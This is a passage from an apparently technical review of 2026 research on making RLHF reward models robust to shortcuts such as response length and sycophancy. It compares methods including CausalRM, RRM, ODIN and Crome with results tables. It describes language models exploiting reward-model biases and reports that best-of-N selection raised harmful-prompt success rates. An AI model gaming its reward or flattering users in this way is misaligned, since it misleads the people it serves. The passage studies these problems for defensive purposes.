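| Yelp | 70.1%, 13.9 | 97.7%, 3.8 | 98.6%, 0.6 |
| IMDB | 73.9%, 18.2 | 88.0%, 11.7 | 57.6%, 6.2 |
| Amazon shoes | 67.0%, 9.9 | 65.3%, 2.3 | 82.4%, 1.8 |

The conditional penalty reduced bias most on every dataset but lowered accuracy on IMDB by 16 points. The marginal penalty did much better on IMDB but did not improve accuracy on Amazon. Wang and colleagues leave this trade-off for future work, so an engineer would have to try both.

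### Letting training choose the spurious part

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, a method meant to avoid naming any attribute. It divides the representation of a response into a "causal" part, which alone determines the reward, and a "non-causal" part. CausalRM trains an adversary to predict the preference from the non-causal part, and uses gradient reversal to train the encoder to prevent this. Another loss requires the two parts together to preserve the original representation.

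CausaLM uses gradient reversal to remove a named concept from the representation that the classifier reads. CausalRM uses it to remove information about the preference from the non-causal part of the representation, which the reward ignores. This could push a shortcut such as response length into the causal part, which the reward uses. If longer responses win 70% of the time, length helps the adversary predict the preference, so training removes length from the non-causal part. The requirement to preserve the representation then favours storing length in the causal part. A separate penalty limits how much information the causal part holds, but no term in the loss identifies length as spurious.

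Yang and colleagues nevertheless report better performance after PPO training on mathematics and dialogue, and less sensitivity to length and sycophancy. These results are evidence that the method can help in practice, but they do not show that it has found the causes of preference, since raters who actually want longer answers could have produced the same preference data.

### When a language model trains against the reward

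A reward model can rank existing responses well and still be a poor target for training. Liu and colleagues therefore used their reward models to select responses and to label pairs for DPO. The table shows how often the resulting responses beat GPT-4's on the AlpacaEval-2 benchmark. The length-controlled win rate adjusts statistically for differences in length. ODIN is an earlier method that learns separate scores for length and quality and discards the length score.

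| Use of the reward | Reward model | Average characters | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Ordinary | 2,416 | 41.1% | 33.5% |
| DPO | ODIN | 1,559 | 37.1% | 48.3% |
| DPO | RRM | 1,723 | 43.3% | 52.5% |
| Best of 64 | Ordinary | 2,992 | 57.6% | 40.5% |
| Best of 64 | RRM | 1,770 | 63.0% | 62.8% |

RRM's advantage persisted after DPO training, at 19 points with length held fixed and 2 points without that adjustment. The larger figure is the right one if length is merely a proxy, but if users want the extra detail in longer responses, the adjustment removes something they value. Leaving out the tied pairs changed the length-controlled rate by less than a point.

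The evidence for Crome comes from best-of-N selection, which does not change the language model. When each reward model chose from 32 responses, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice to RRM's in 45% of cases and RRM's in 22%, with ties in the rest. In a safety test, however, choosing from more responses made the results less safe with all three reward models. With Crome, the success rate of harmful prompts rose from 32.2% with two responses to 39.4% with 32. With the other two, it rose further, to about 42%.

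Removing one shortcut can also cause new problems. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and subtracted a penalty for each token from the reward. The responses became shorter, as intended, but they also expressed more confidence and were less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither the increase in confidence nor the drop in accuracy occurred without the penalty. Multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same, so an engineer who checked only that and response length would have missed both problems.

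They also prove that no evaluation score computed on a fixed collection of responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or overcorrects, even if the true reward of each response is known. Training depends on the size of the rewards as well as their order, and it produces responses that the collection may not contain. For example, suppose a language model initially gives two responses equal probability and the weight on staying close to the original model is 1. If one reward model assigns the responses rewards of 1 and 0, the trained language model produces the first response 73% of the time. If another assigns 4 and 0, that rises to 98%. A ranking benchmark would give both reward models the same result.

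Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none came with enough evidence to establish success. They recommend testing a correction with at least two starting language models, under best-of-N selection or full training, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. Corrections can also fail on ordinary responses. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), one correction raised the rank correlation between reward and length from 0.37 to 0.44.

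*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) applies the requirement to the language model's behaviour. If only the demographic information in a prompt changes, the conclusions, recommendations and tone of the responses should keep the same distribution, although the wording may differ. Open-ended responses are difficult to compare this way, so the method compares their scores from a reward model instead. If the reward model scores equivalent answers differently because of their wording, the scores could suggest unequal treatment where there is none.
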